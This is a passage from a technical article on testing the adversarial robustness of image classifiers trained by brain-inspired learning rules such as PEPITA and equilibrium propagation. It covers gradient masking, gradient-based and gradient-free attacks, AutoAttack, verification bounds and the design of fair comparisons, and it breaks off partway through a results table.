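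The CIFAR-100 results are another clue, because the PEPITA networks' accuracy under attack varied much more with the learning rate than with whether they had trained on adversarial examples. It was 2.9 percent or less at learning rates of 0.021 and 0.029, and about 17 percent at 0.041 and 0.061. Under PGD, the networks trained on PGD examples scored 2.9 percent, while those trained only on clean images scored 16.76 percent at nearly three times the learning rate.

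Choosing the learning rate by accuracy under attack makes masking more likely. The search keeps whichever of the 50 settings the attack fails against most often, whether because the network has no nearby adversarial examples or because the attack has stalled.

PEPITA might saturate more easily than BP in this comparison because of how it uses the output error. In the paper's formulas, BP multiplies that error by the slope of the softmax, so its updates to the last layer shrink roughly as $e^{-2m}$ once an image has a large margin $m$. PEPITA uses the error without this factor, and the error shrinks as $e^{-m}$. If nothing else limited margins, they would grow with the logarithm of training time under PEPITA and with half that logarithm under BP. PEPITA's margins would then be about twice as large late in training, although robustness need not have changed.

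No one has shown that PGD stalled on these networks. The suspicion is inferred from the published tables, and some of the figures do not fit a simple explanation based on learning rates. On CIFAR-10, PEPITA used a learning rate of 0.012 for training on both clean images and PGD examples, yet accuracy under attack was 0.00 percent with the former and 44.94 percent with the latter. Clean accuracy fell by seven points, as one would expect from genuine adversarial training. But adversarial training can also teach a network to mask its gradients, because it rewards a low loss on the images the attack produces, and a network can achieve that by making the attack produce harmless images.

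Real robustness at a budget of 0.3 is also more plausible on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so a network that in effect rounds each pixel to 0 or 1 would undo most of the attacker's changes. The same rounding would not work on photographs. Even on MNIST, a fully connected layer seems unlikely to learn it without training on attacks.

The paper omits several details that would help decide the matter. It gives squared error as the training loss but does not name the loss that the attack maximised. The experiments used the AdverTorch library, whose README, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, shows an example of PGD with PyTorch's cross-entropy, but the study may have used a different loss. PyTorch's cross-entropy expects raw scores. If it receives the output of a softmax layer, it applies a second softmax, which limits the loss for ten classes to between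 about 1.46 and 2.46. The gradient still shrinks as it passes through the first softmax.

The size of the attack budget also depends on the input scale. Dellaferrera and Kreiman scaled pixels from 0 to 1, and Tristany Farinha and colleagues report using the same training scheme. If they had instead divided the pixels by their standard deviation, a common step, a budget of 0.3 would correspond to about 0.09 on MNIST and 0.07 on CIFAR-10 on the 0-to-1 scale. The CIFAR-10 result would still be extraordinary, because 0.07 is more than twice the usual budget. The study's public code repository should show the attack loss, the output layer, the scaling and whether dropout was off during the attack, as random dropout would add noise to the gradient.

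Tristany Farinha and colleagues note that they ran only FGSM and PGD and that other attacks deserve study. Literature searches found no re-attack on their networks. A quick first test would be to retrain the MNIST network at a learning rate of 0.378, record the margins, remove the softmax and repeat the same 40 steps of PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss. If accuracy collapsed, the published figure would be an artefact of the loss function. If it stayed near 97 percent, saturation could not be the explanation, and the next step would be to try the stronger attacks below.

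### Strengthening the attack

Before running more attacks, the experimenter can record each test image's margin and the share of its pixel derivatives that are exactly zero. Margins above 16 in single precision, or many zeros, mean the results from cross-entropy attacks are unreliable. The experimenter can then repeat the attack with all the scores divided by 10, 100 and 1,000, as Croce and Hein did. Dividing the scores by a constant cannot change the true robust accuracy, so any change in the measured figure is an error of the attack.

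Adding steps is the most common way to strengthen PGD, but it is often the least useful. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size the loss levels off after a few iterations unless the steps are extremely small, and that small steps do not lead to better final results. A flat curve of accuracy against the number of steps may therefore only mean that PGD is stuck. The curve is more convincing if it levels off at the same accuracy for several step sizes and losses. Croce and Hein used steps of a tenth, a quarter and twice the budget. Steps of twice the budget worked best on some models with masked gradients, even though each step moves the image from one edge of the permitted range to the other. The PEPITA study used 40 steps of 0.1, each a third of the budget, which is a reasonable step size but the only one it used.

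Random restarts repeat the attack from other starting points within the budget, and an image counts as robust only if every attempt fails. Restarts help when the loss surface has many local maxima, but they do little against saturation because the gradient is usually just as small at the other starting points.

Auto-PGD adjusts the step size automatically, so the user does not have to choose it. It starts with a step size of twice the budget, and each iteration carries over a quarter of the previous movement to smooth the path. At fixed checkpoints, which in a run of 100 iterations come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, it checks whether to halve the step size. It does so if fewer than 75 percent of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size did not change at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since then. After each halving, it returns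 to the best image found so far. The large early steps let the attack explore the whole permitted range, and the smaller later steps refine the best image.

Croce and Hein compared it with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness. The table gives the mean robust accuracy after each attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. The PGD column shows the version that was most often the strongest of the six.

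| Loss | PGD (%) | Auto-PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84 | 54.00 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 50.42 | 49.46 |
| DLR | 50.47 | 48.53 |

Changing the loss lowered the average by more than four points, while changing the algorithm lowered it by one or two, so the loss is the better thing to change if an experimenter has time for only one improvement. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy can stall on a saturated network just as PGD does, which is why AutoAttack also runs Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, targeting nine wrong classes in turn.

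In its original evaluation, the full AutoAttack suite gave lower robust accuracy than published for all but two of more than 50 models, and over ten points lower for 13 of them. It is a sensible minimum test, but passing it does not guarantee robustness. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) documents extreme gradient masking in fully differentiable networks with a denoising stage in front of the classifier. Using a plain architecture without random or discontinuous parts, as in the PEPITA study, therefore does not rule out masking.

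The last sweep varies the budget. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 it should run from zero to 1, with small increments at the low end, where accuracy normally falls most. Accuracy should fall as the budget grows and must be zero at a budget of 1, because the attack can then replace one test image with another. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that, for its defence, accuracy falls smoothly to zero as the budget grows, and loss and accuracy converge smoothly as PGD takes more steps.

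### The warning signs

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined a series of published defences in 2018 and broke most of those that relied on masking. According to *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, they attributed masking to non-differentiable components, randomness and components that make gradients vanish. They also listed five warning signs, only one of which readers can check in the PEPITA study.

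| Warning sign | Evidence on PEPITA |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack does better than an iterative one | Not present: PGD does slightly better than FGSM, by 0.1 to 0.4 points |
| A black-box attack does better than a white-box one | No black-box attack |
| An attack with an unlimited budget leaves some accuracy | One budget only |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed | No random sampling |
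| A larger budget does not lower accuracy | One budget only |

Carlini and colleagues extended this list in their 2019 guidelines. They ask for accuracy plotted against perturbation budget, evidence that the attack has converged, a comparison with random noise of the same size, and an attack designed for the particular defence. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the guidelines could report inflated robustness, mostly because each new defence needed its own attack settings. A single warning sign can be enough to reject a result, though finding none proves little. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) applied such checks to competing defences and concluded that two of them, CAAA and SODEF, masked their gradients, because black-box attacks beat white-box AutoAttack on them. For its own defence, it searched the permitted range of perturbations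 by brute force and found no higher loss than along the gradient.

More recent work has mostly refined the tools. Yu and colleagues show how an attacker can calculate and reduce rounding error. Barron and colleagues identify the margins at which the failure occurs, which gives experimenters a threshold to check in advance. AutoAttack remains the usual standard for testing defences, which is the reason *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) gives for using it.

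Studies of brain-like learning rules have been slower to adopt it. *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations* (2026) reports that networks trained with a new local rule stay stable under PGD up to a perturbation of 0.1 and then lose accuracy linearly, but it names only FGSM and PGD as attacks. The decline shows that PGD has some effect on these networks, but the flat part of the curve could reflect either real robustness or margins so large that cross-entropy gives no usable direction until the perturbation has reduced them. Repeating the attack with a loss on the raw scores would help distinguish the two explanations.

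## Attacks that need no gradient, and bounds that need no attack

An attack that only submits images and reads the outputs cannot follow a wrong gradient, because it doesn't use gradients. If two networks give the same outputs for every image, the attack works the same way on both, whichever rules trained them. However, gradient-free attacks usually need far more computation than PGD and often find fewer adversarial examples on ordinary networks, so the experimenter has to show that the attack had enough queries to succeed.

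### Random search on the scores

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced an attack that needs the image, its label, the budget $\epsilon$ and the network's scores. The attack tries to push the margin below zero. It first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifting every colour channel up or down by the full $\epsilon$. It then picks a square at a random position, moves all the pixels in it to $x+\epsilon$ or $x-\epsilon$, with one random sign per colour channel, and queries the network. It keeps the change if the margin has fallen; otherwise it discards the change and tries another square.

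The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. If the first one covers 5 percent of a CIFAR-10 image, its side shrinks from seven pixels to one over the course of 10,000 queries. On an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with a budget of 0.05, the attack fooled the network on every image it had classified correctly. The attack took 73 queries on average, with a median of 11.

Squares work well because convolutional filters respond to small patches of the image. This reason does not apply to a fully connected network like the one in the PEPITA study, which has no such filters. When Andriushchenko and colleagues changed scattered pixels with independent signs, the attack on the ResNet-50 took 401 queries on average but still never failed. For a fully connected network, it seems sensible to run both the square and scattered-pixel versions with a generous query limit. The size of the first square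 also matters. On adversarially trained MNIST networks, it covered 80 percent of the image, and the attack had 20,000 queries and 50 restarts.

Saturated outputs can also stop this search. If the softmax probability of the correct class has rounded to 1, small changes to the image usually leave the difference between the two highest probabilities at 1, so the attack rejects every proposal. Running the attack on the raw scores avoids this.

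### Estimating the gradient from random differences

SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) is an optimisation method that Spall published in 1992. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, turned it into an attack. It estimates the gradient of the margin $m$ from $n$ random directions $v_i$, whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$:

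$$\hat g = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{m(x+\delta v_i)-m(x-\delta v_i)}{2\delta}\,v_i .$$

Here $\delta$ is a small number, 0.01 in their experiments. The attack takes a step that lowers the margin, projects the image back into the budget as PGD does, and repeats.

The noise in this estimate follows from a short calculation. If the margin is close to linear over the distance $\delta$ and has gradient $g$, each quotient equals $v_i\cdot g$. Component $j$ of a single sample is then

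$$(v_i\cdot g)\,v_{ij} = g_j + \sum_{k\neq j} g_k\,v_{ik}v_{ij}.$$

The sum on the right averages to zero, but in any one sample it mixes in the derivatives of all the other pixels. Over $n$ samples the standard deviation is

$$\mathrm{sd}(\hat g_j)=\sqrt{\frac{\|g\|_2^2-g_j^2}{n}}\approx\frac{\|g\|_2}{\sqrt n}.$$

Halving the noise therefore takes four times as many samples. If all $d$ derivatives have the same size, the noise is $\sqrt{(d-1)/n}$ times that size. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, this gives the following figures for a single sign step. Efficiency is again the share of the best possible drop in the score.

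| Samples $n$ | Noise relative to derivative | Correct signs | Efficiency $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3.5 | 61% | 0.23 |
| 2,048 | 1.2 | 79% | 0.59 |
| 8,192 | 0.6 | 95% | 0.90 |

Many steps work better than one because the errors partly cancel, but too few samples per step can still make an undefended network look robust. Uesato and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet at a perturbation budget of 2/255, with up to 300 steps. Accuracy was 29 percent with 256 samples per step, 2 percent with 2,048 and zero with 8,192. Their main experiments used 8,192 samples and up to 100 steps. Each sample takes two forward passes, so a full run takes about 1.6 million passes per image, though many runs ended within ten steps. That much computation is practical for an MNIST network with one hidden layer.

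SPSA can break defences that block ordinary gradients. PixelDefend, which cleans each image with a generative model before classifying it, kept 75 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack in its original evaluation, but about 10 percent under SPSA. SPSA still relies on differences in the output, so if the chosen loss is flat over a distance of $\delta$, its two evaluations are equal and the gradient estimate is zero. Andriushchenko and colleagues warn that masking can mislead finite-difference attacks for this reason. Running SPSA on a saturated cross-entropy loss therefore does not independently check a PGD result on the same loss.

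### Attacks that use only the predicted label

Saturation does not affect an attack that uses only the predicted label. The Boundary Attack, from Brendel, Rauber and Bethge's *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), starts from random noise that the network misclassifies and moves towards the original image. At each step it tries a random sideways move that keeps the distance to the original constant, then a small move towards the original. If the network still gives a wrong label, the attack keeps the new image. It adjusts the size of the sideways moves so that about half of them produce an image that is still misclassified, and it has converged when the steps towards the original shrink to zero.

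The Boundary Attack found adversarial examples on networks protected by defensive distillation, where FGSM failed. On MNIST, the median squared perturbation per pixel was 0.0042 for the distilled network and 0.0036 for an undistilled one. The attack needs a lot of computation, about 1.2 million forward passes per image on a ResNet-50. It also minimises Euclidean distance, so it is a poor test of a claim about the largest change to any pixel.

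HopSkipJump gets more out of each query. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, begin by blending the original image with noise until the label changes. A binary search between this image and the original then finds a point $x_t$ close to the decision boundary. Around that point the attack tests $B$ random directions $u_b$ of length one and records $\phi=+1$ where the label is wrong and $\phi=-1$ where it is right. The average

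$$\hat g=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x_t+\delta u_b)\,u_b$$

points roughly along the gradient. The attack steps in that direction, halving the step until the label is wrong, and searches for the boundary again. The number of directions grows as $100\sqrt t$ with the round $t$, so 25 rounds take about 8,600 queries plus those for the searches.

Chen and colleagues compared the two attacks on undefended networks. The table gives the median size of the smallest $\ell_\infty$ perturbation found.

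| Queries per image | Boundary, CIFAR-10 | HopSkipJump, CIFAR-10 | Boundary, MNIST | HopSkipJump, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.127 | 0.023 | 0.788 | 0.235 |
| 5,000 | 0.105 | 0.008 | 0.700 | 0.167 |
| 20,000 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.243 | 0.136 |

The CIFAR-10 figures are for a 20-layer ResNet. At the usual budget of 8/255, or 0.031, the Boundary Attack with 5,000 queries would make more than half of the images look robust, even though the network has no defence. HopSkipJump needs 1,000 queries to bring the median distance below that budget. A single run also gives a curve of accuracy against budget, because an image counts as broken at every budget above the distance found.

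Both attacks need a sharp boundary. When a defence added randomness to its decisions, Chen and colleagues found that the binary search became unstable, and they had to loosen its tolerance. Networks that keep dropout or other noise on at test time would cause the same problem. *ADBA* (2024) uses fewer queries by comparing two directions without locating the boundary exactly. If only one of them changes the label at a given distance, that direction is better.

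### Transfer from a BP twin

In a transfer attack, the experimenter uses backpropagation (BP) to train a second network with the same architecture and data as the network under test. The experimenter then runs PGD on the second network, using its exact gradient, and gives the resulting adversarial images to the network under test to classify. The attack requires one training run and one query per image. It works best when the loss is computed on the raw scores and when several BP-trained networks are attacked together, because an image that fools all of them is more likely to fool another network.

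If images made on another model fool the target, the target is not robust on those images, because the perturbations lie within the budget. If they don't fool it, that is much weaker evidence of robustness, because the perturbations were made for a different function. Uesato and colleagues tested a defence that places a trained denoiser in front of an ImageNet classifier. The defended system was 75 percent accurate on images made on the undefended classifier, but PGD on the whole system reduced its accuracy to zero.

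Transfer can also work in one direction and fail in the other. Take two linear classifiers of three pixels whose scores have the gradients

$$g_A=(10,\,1,\,1),\qquad g_B=(1,\,-1,\,-1).$$

The best attack on B lowers the first pixel and raises the other two. The same attack reduces A's score by $10-1-1=8$ per unit of budget, two thirds of the largest possible reduction. The best attack on A lowers all three pixels. This raises B's score by 1 per unit, whereas a direct attack would lower it by 3. An experimenter who tested B only with attacks transferred from A might conclude that B is robust.

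The same caution applies when images made on the new network fail to fool the BP twin. The images may exploit features that the twin does not use, or they may not fool the new network either, as happened with Akrout's FA examples. The experimenter should first confirm that the images fool the network they were made on. The experimenter can then use the second BP network, suggested earlier as a test of shared features, to estimate how much transfer to expect.

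### AutoAttack and the worst case for each image

Different attacks often succeed on different images. If attack $k$ produces the perturbation $\delta_i^{(k)}$ for image $i$, the right way to combine them is

$$\mathrm{RA}_{\text{all}}(\epsilon)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_k \mathbf 1\big[f(x_i+\delta_i^{(k)})=y_i\big].$$

An image counts toward robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly after every attack, since a single adversarial example rules it out. Averaging the accuracies under several attacks doesn't measure this, and even the lowest of them can be too high. If one attack fools the network on half of the images and another fools it on the other half, accuracy is 50 percent under each attack, but robust accuracy is zero.

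AutoAttack applies this rule to four attacks. Two are the versions of Auto-PGD described earlier, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with the DLR loss. The third, FAB, uses gradients of the raw scores to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth is Square with 5,000 queries. Each run of the first three takes 100 iterations, and all settings stay fixed, so nobody can tune them to favour one network.

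Three of AutoAttack's four attacks use gradients. If an experimenter runs AutoAttack on an FA network inside its training software, those three may all follow the same wrong gradient, leaving only Square reliable. A paper that reports AutoAttack results therefore still needs the finite-difference check. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), other attacks sometimes reduce accuracy further than AutoAttack does, so RobustBench lists the lowest known accuracy for each defence beside the AutoAttack figure.

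### When the attacks disagree

Croce and Hein give the result of each component for dozens of published CIFAR-10 defences. Four of these defences, by Xiao et al., Pang et al., Chan et al. and Madry et al., show what differences between the components' results can mean. The figures are accuracies in percent at a budget of about 0.031.

| Defence | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
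|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Chan | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |

The adversarially trained model of Madry and colleagues shows the normal pattern on CIFAR-10. The gradient attacks give similar results, and Square does about nine points worse. On Xiao's model, Square does better than every white-box attack, which is a warning sign of masked or wrong gradients. FAB does not fool the network on any additional image. Accuracy under all the attacks combined is lower still, because the gradient attacks broke some images that Square had missed.

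On Pang's model, the Square attack leaves 35.82 percent accuracy, far below the 89.48 percent left by the cross-entropy attack. This gap reveals gradient masking, but Square's score is still well above the true robust accuracy, which is zero. When a gradient-free attack lowers accuracy more than a gradient attack, the experimenter should repair the gradient attack and rerun it instead of reporting the gradient-free score as the robust accuracy.

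Square left Chan's model with 71.43 percent accuracy, although its true robust accuracy is at most 0.26 percent. The Square result alone would have made the network look very robust. A failed gradient-free attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the same attack, with the same number of queries, breaks a BP network with the same architecture and similar clean accuracy. Hamzaoui and Baghdadi's comparison does not meet this condition, because Square left their BP-trained ResNet-56 with 51.6 percent accuracy, while Auto-PGD reduced its accuracy to zero. If the attack breaks the BP network but not the other one, that is some evidence for the learning rule. It is not proof, since a rougher score surface can slow random search without removing any adversarial examples, in which case more queries should narrow the gap.

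MNIST needs separate treatment because Square often wins there by a small margin, even against adversarially trained networks. Croce and Hein tested nine published MNIST defences at a budget of 0.3. Square was the best single attack on eight of them, usually by one to six points, and tied for best on the ninth. A margin that small does not point to a programming error, but a gap of 50 points would.

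Agreement between different kinds of attack is mildly reassuring, though they could all miss the same adversarial examples. Uesato and colleagues ran SPSA on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, and it succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2 percent of images. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports that its strongest model had 64.9 percent accuracy under SPSA and 61.1 percent under PGD, and treats this as evidence against gradient masking.

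### Proving robustness in small networks

Verification does not depend on how strong an attack is. A verifier computes a lower bound on the margin over all perturbations within the budget. If this bound is positive, the image has no adversarial example within the budget. The share of test images that pass is the verified accuracy, which cannot exceed the true robust accuracy.

Interval bounds are the cheapest method and cost about as much as two forward passes. They give each value in the network a centre $c$ and a half-width $r$, and a layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$ transforms them as

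$$c' = Wc+b,\qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then replaces negative limits by zero.

The two-input network used earlier for the gradient check shows how this works. At the input $(1,\ 0.5)$ its score was 0.4, and the smallest budget that could bring the score to zero was 0.1. Each hidden unit adds or subtracts the two inputs, so a budget of $\epsilon$ lets each of them fall by $2\epsilon$. Hence $h_1\ge 0.5-2\epsilon$ and $h_2\ge 1.5-2\epsilon$ as long as both stay positive, and

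$$s = 2h_1+h_2-2.1 \;\ge\; 2(0.5-2\epsilon)+(1.5-2\epsilon)-2.1 = 0.4-6\epsilon .$$

At $\epsilon=0.05$ the bound is 0.1, which proves that no attack can succeed. At $\epsilon=0.08$ the bound is $-0.08$, which proves nothing, although the network is still robust because the true minimum is $0.4-4\epsilon=0.08$. The bound is loose because it treats the two units as independent, when no single image can minimise both. The second input must rise to minimise $h_1$ and fall to minimise $h_2$.

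Linear relaxation keeps track of such dependencies. CROWN, a method from 2018, bounds each unit by linear functions of the layer below and substitutes backwards until only the input remains. At $\epsilon=0.08$ both units are certain to be active, so the score is exactly $3x_1-x_2-2.1$ and the bound is exact. Looseness comes back only when a unit's input $z$ can have either sign. If $z$ lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, the ReLU output $h$ satisfies

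$$\alpha z \;\le\; h \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1 .$$

Later versions such as α-CROWN choose the slope $\alpha$ for each unit to make the final bound as tight as possible.

Exact search removes the remaining error by splitting each undecided unit into two cases, active and inactive, and solving both. β-CROWN combines this splitting with linear bounds, so it can often discard a whole group of cases at once. At $\epsilon=0.3$ the first hidden unit of the small network becomes undecided. With the slope $\alpha=1$ the linear bound is $-0.80$, but with $\alpha=0.5$ it is $2x_1-2.1\ge-0.70$, which is already the exact minimum. In larger networks a gap between the bound and the exact minimum usually remains even with the best slopes.

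| Budget | Interval bound | Linear bound with $\alpha=1$ | Exact minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.08 | −0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.30 | −1.20 | −0.80 | −0.70 |

With $k$ undecided units there can be up to $2^k$ cases, so the difficulty depends more on $k$ than on the number of weights. The leading verifiers can handle some convolutional networks with millions of weights, mostly at small budgets. A public competition compares verifiers every year. The 2025 round had eight teams, 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended ones, and teams had to fix their settings before the final tests became public (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Earlier rounds included fully connected MNIST networks with two to six hidden layers of 256 units, at budgets of 0.03 and 0.05.

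Verifying small fully connected networks trained by other rules should therefore be feasible at budgets of a few hundredths. It should be much harder at the budget of 0.3 used in the PEPITA study. Suppose a hidden unit has 784 incoming weights with an average size of 0.02. A budget of 0.3 can then move its input by up to 4.7 in either direction, and a budget of 0.01 by up to 0.16. If inputs to the hidden units are usually below 1 in size, the larger budget leaves the sign of the input uncertain for nearly all of the 1,024 units, while the smaller budget leaves it fixed for many of them.

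Bounds are tighter for networks trained for verification. Croce and Hein's table includes an MNIST network that Huan Zhang and colleagues trained this way. At a budget of 0.3, its verified accuracy is 93.32 percent and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 93.96 percent, so its true robust accuracy is between those two figures, which are 0.64 points apart. It was the most robust MNIST model in Croce and Hein's evaluation. The PEPITA network's reported 97.56 percent, with no training for robustness, would be more than three points higher.

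Ordinary training does not produce tight bounds, so a verified accuracy of zero is no evidence that a network is vulnerable. Comparing two learning rules by verified accuracy alone is as misleading as comparing them by a weak attack. Interval bounds grow with the absolute values of the weights, so a rule that leaves many weights near zero could score better for that reason. A network's true robust accuracy lies between its verified accuracy and its accuracy under attack, and a comparison is conclusive when the two networks' ranges do not overlap. If a feedback alignment network has a verified accuracy of 20 percent and an attack reduces its BP twin to 15 percent on the same images and budget, the first network is more robust on those images, even if the attack was weak. If the verified accuracy is 10 percent, the comparison is inconclusive, and the next step is exact search on the images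 that neither the bounds nor the attack settled. Given enough time, the search will either prove that an image has no adversarial example within the budget or find one that the attack missed.

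## Separating the learning rule from the architecture

Feedback alignment and PEPITA can train an ordinary feedforward network, so the fair comparison is with the same network trained by backpropagation (BP). Many other rules are used with different architectures. Equilibrium propagation needs layers that send signals in both directions, Hebbian rules often add competition between units or limits on the weights, and spiking networks communicate in discrete pulses. If such a network withstands attacks better than an ordinary BP-trained one, the reason may be the recurrence, sparsity or normalisation rather than the learning rule. Min and Vidal's digit experiments showed that a new activation function can raise robustness without changing the learning rule.

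### The two-by-two design

Take an ordinary architecture A, a special architecture B, and two rules, BP and a new rule N. Training each architecture with each rule gives four networks. Most papers compare only two of them, the special network with the new rule and the ordinary network with BP. Their difference in robust accuracy is a sum of two effects:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{RA}(B,N)-\mathrm{RA}(A,\mathrm{BP}) ={}& \big[\mathrm{RA}(B,N)-\mathrm{RA}(B,\mathrm{BP})\big]\\
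&+\big[\mathrm{RA}(B,\mathrm{BP})-\mathrm{RA}(A,\mathrm{BP})\big].
\end{aligned}
$$

The first bracket is the effect of the rule within architecture B, and the second is the effect of the architecture under BP. Nobody can tell them apart without training architecture B with BP. Suppose the four networks scored as follows (the figures are invented):

| Robust accuracy (%) | BP | New rule |
|---|---|---|
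| Ordinary network | 10 | 12 |
| Recurrent network | 38 | 40 |

Comparing only the 10 percent and 40 percent networks would make the new rule appear to add 30 points, when the rule adds 2 and the recurrence adds 28. If the recurrent network had scored 10 percent with BP, the rule would add 30 points in that architecture and still only 2 in the ordinary one. Researchers should therefore report the rule's effect separately for each architecture rather than average it.

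Architecture here means everything that defines the network's function apart from the weight values: the connections, the activation function, any normalisation or constraint on the signs of the weights, how the network gives its answer, and the number of settling steps at test time. The loss function and data augmentation have to match as well.

Comparing learning rules within one architecture can also reduce the error caused by weak attacks. A recurrent or constrained network may be harder to attack for reasons unrelated to its weights. This tends to inflate the robustness scores of both networks with that architecture, so part of the inflation cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

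Sometimes one of the four networks cannot be trained, because equilibrium propagation, for example, does not work on a network without feedback connections. This matters little, since isolating the effect of the rule only requires training the special architecture with both rules, and BP can train almost any differentiable network, including recurrent ones.

### How equilibrium propagation works

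Scellier and Bengio introduced equilibrium propagation (EP) in 2017. An EP network does not compute its answer in one pass. Its layers exchange signals until their activities stop changing. A single function $\Phi$ of the image $x$ and the activities $s$ governs this process. For fully connected layers, in the form given by Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues (2024), in *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained with Equilibrium Propagation?*, it is

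$$\Phi(x,s)=\sum_{n} (s^{n+1})^{\top} W_{n+1}\, s^{n}, \qquad s^0=x .$$

Convolutional layers use a convolution and pooling in place of the matrix product. The literature calls $\Phi$ an energy. At each time step, every layer takes the value of the derivative of $\Phi$ with respect to its own activity. Leaving out the activation function, this gives

$$s^{n}_{t+1} = W_n\, s^{n-1}_t + W_{n+1}^{\top}\, s^{n+1}_t .$$

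In equilibrium propagation (EP), each layer receives input from the layer below and, through the transposed weights, from the layer above. This makes the weight symmetry that neuroscientists object to part of the architecture, and *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations* lists EP among the rules that do not solve the weight transport problem.

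Training has two phases. In the free phase, the image stays fixed and the network runs until it reaches a steady state $s_*$. The nudged phase starts from that state and adds a small pull towards the right answer:

$$s_{t+1}^{\beta}=\frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial s}(x,s_t^{\beta})-\beta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial s}(s_t^{\beta},y).$$

The network settles again, at a slightly different state $s_*^{\beta}$. The weights then change in proportion to

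$$\frac1\beta\left(\frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial W}(x,s_*^{\beta})-\frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial W}(x,s_*)\right).$$

For the weight between two units with activities $s_i$ and $s_j$, the derivative of $\Phi$ is the product $s_i s_j$. The update is this product after nudging minus the product before nudging, so it depends only on the activities of the two units the weight connects.

This local rule approximates an exact gradient. Define

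$$F(s,W,\beta)=\Phi(x,s)-\tfrac12\|s\|^2-\beta L(s,y).$$

The settled state is a stationary point of $F$ with respect to $s$. Let $G(W,\beta)$ be the value of $F$ at that point. Because a small shift in $s$ leaves $F$ unchanged there, the derivative of $G$ with respect to $\beta$ is $-L$, and its derivative with respect to $W$ is $\partial\Phi/\partial W$. Differentiating $G$ in either order gives the same result, so

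$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial W}(x,s_*^{\beta})\Big|_{\beta=0} = -\frac{dL(s_*,y)}{dW}.$$

The left side is the EP update as the nudge tends to zero, and the right side is the exact negative gradient of the settled network's loss. EP is inexact only because $\beta$ is finite and the phases stop before the network has settled completely.

An example with two units shows the size of the error. An input of 1 feeds a hidden unit $h$ with weight 1, and $h$ exchanges signals with an output unit $y$ through the weight $v=0.5$. They settle where $h=1+0.5y$ and $y=0.5h$, which gives $h=4/3$ and $y=2/3$. With a target of 1 and the loss $\tfrac12(y-1)^2$, the exact downhill gradient for $v$ is 0.741. The symmetric version in the table nudges the output once towards the target and once away from it, then divides the difference by $2\beta$.

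| Nudge $\beta$ | One-sided update | Symmetric update | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.661 | 0.751 | 0.741 |
| 0.01 | 0.732 | 0.741 | 0.741 |

BP can train the same network by treating each settling step as a layer and sending the error back through all the steps, which is called backpropagation through time (BPTT). In *Updates of Equilibrium Prop Match Gradients of Backprop Through Time*, Ernoult, Grollier and colleagues (2019) proved that the updates of a discrete-time version of EP equal those of BPTT step by step. For more standard network dynamics, the match was approximate, and the two methods performed equally well. Their convolutional network had an error of about 1 percent on MNIST.

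If EP and BPTT change the weights of the same network in nearly the same way, they should produce nearly the same robustness. A large advantage of an EP network over an ordinary feedforward one would then come mainly from the architecture.

### The robustness of EP networks

Mansingh and colleagues trained an EP network with four convolutional layers and a fully connected output layer that does not take part in the settling. They compared it with a BP-trained feedforward network with the same overall layout, adversarially trained versions of that network, and a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The results are means over five seeds.

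PGD ran for 20 steps with a step size of one eighth of the perturbation budget, under both the $\ell_\infty$ and Euclidean ($\ell_2$) norms. Square ran on 600 images per dataset. The study's version of AutoAttack replaced FAB with DeepFool, which searches for the nearest decision boundary, so its results are not strictly comparable with RobustBench's. Adversarial training for the network in the table used $\ell_2$ perturbations of up to 0.5.

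| Accuracy (%) | BP, CIFAR-10 | EP, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, CIFAR-10 | BP, CIFAR-100 | EP, CIFAR-100 | Adversarial, CIFAR-100 |
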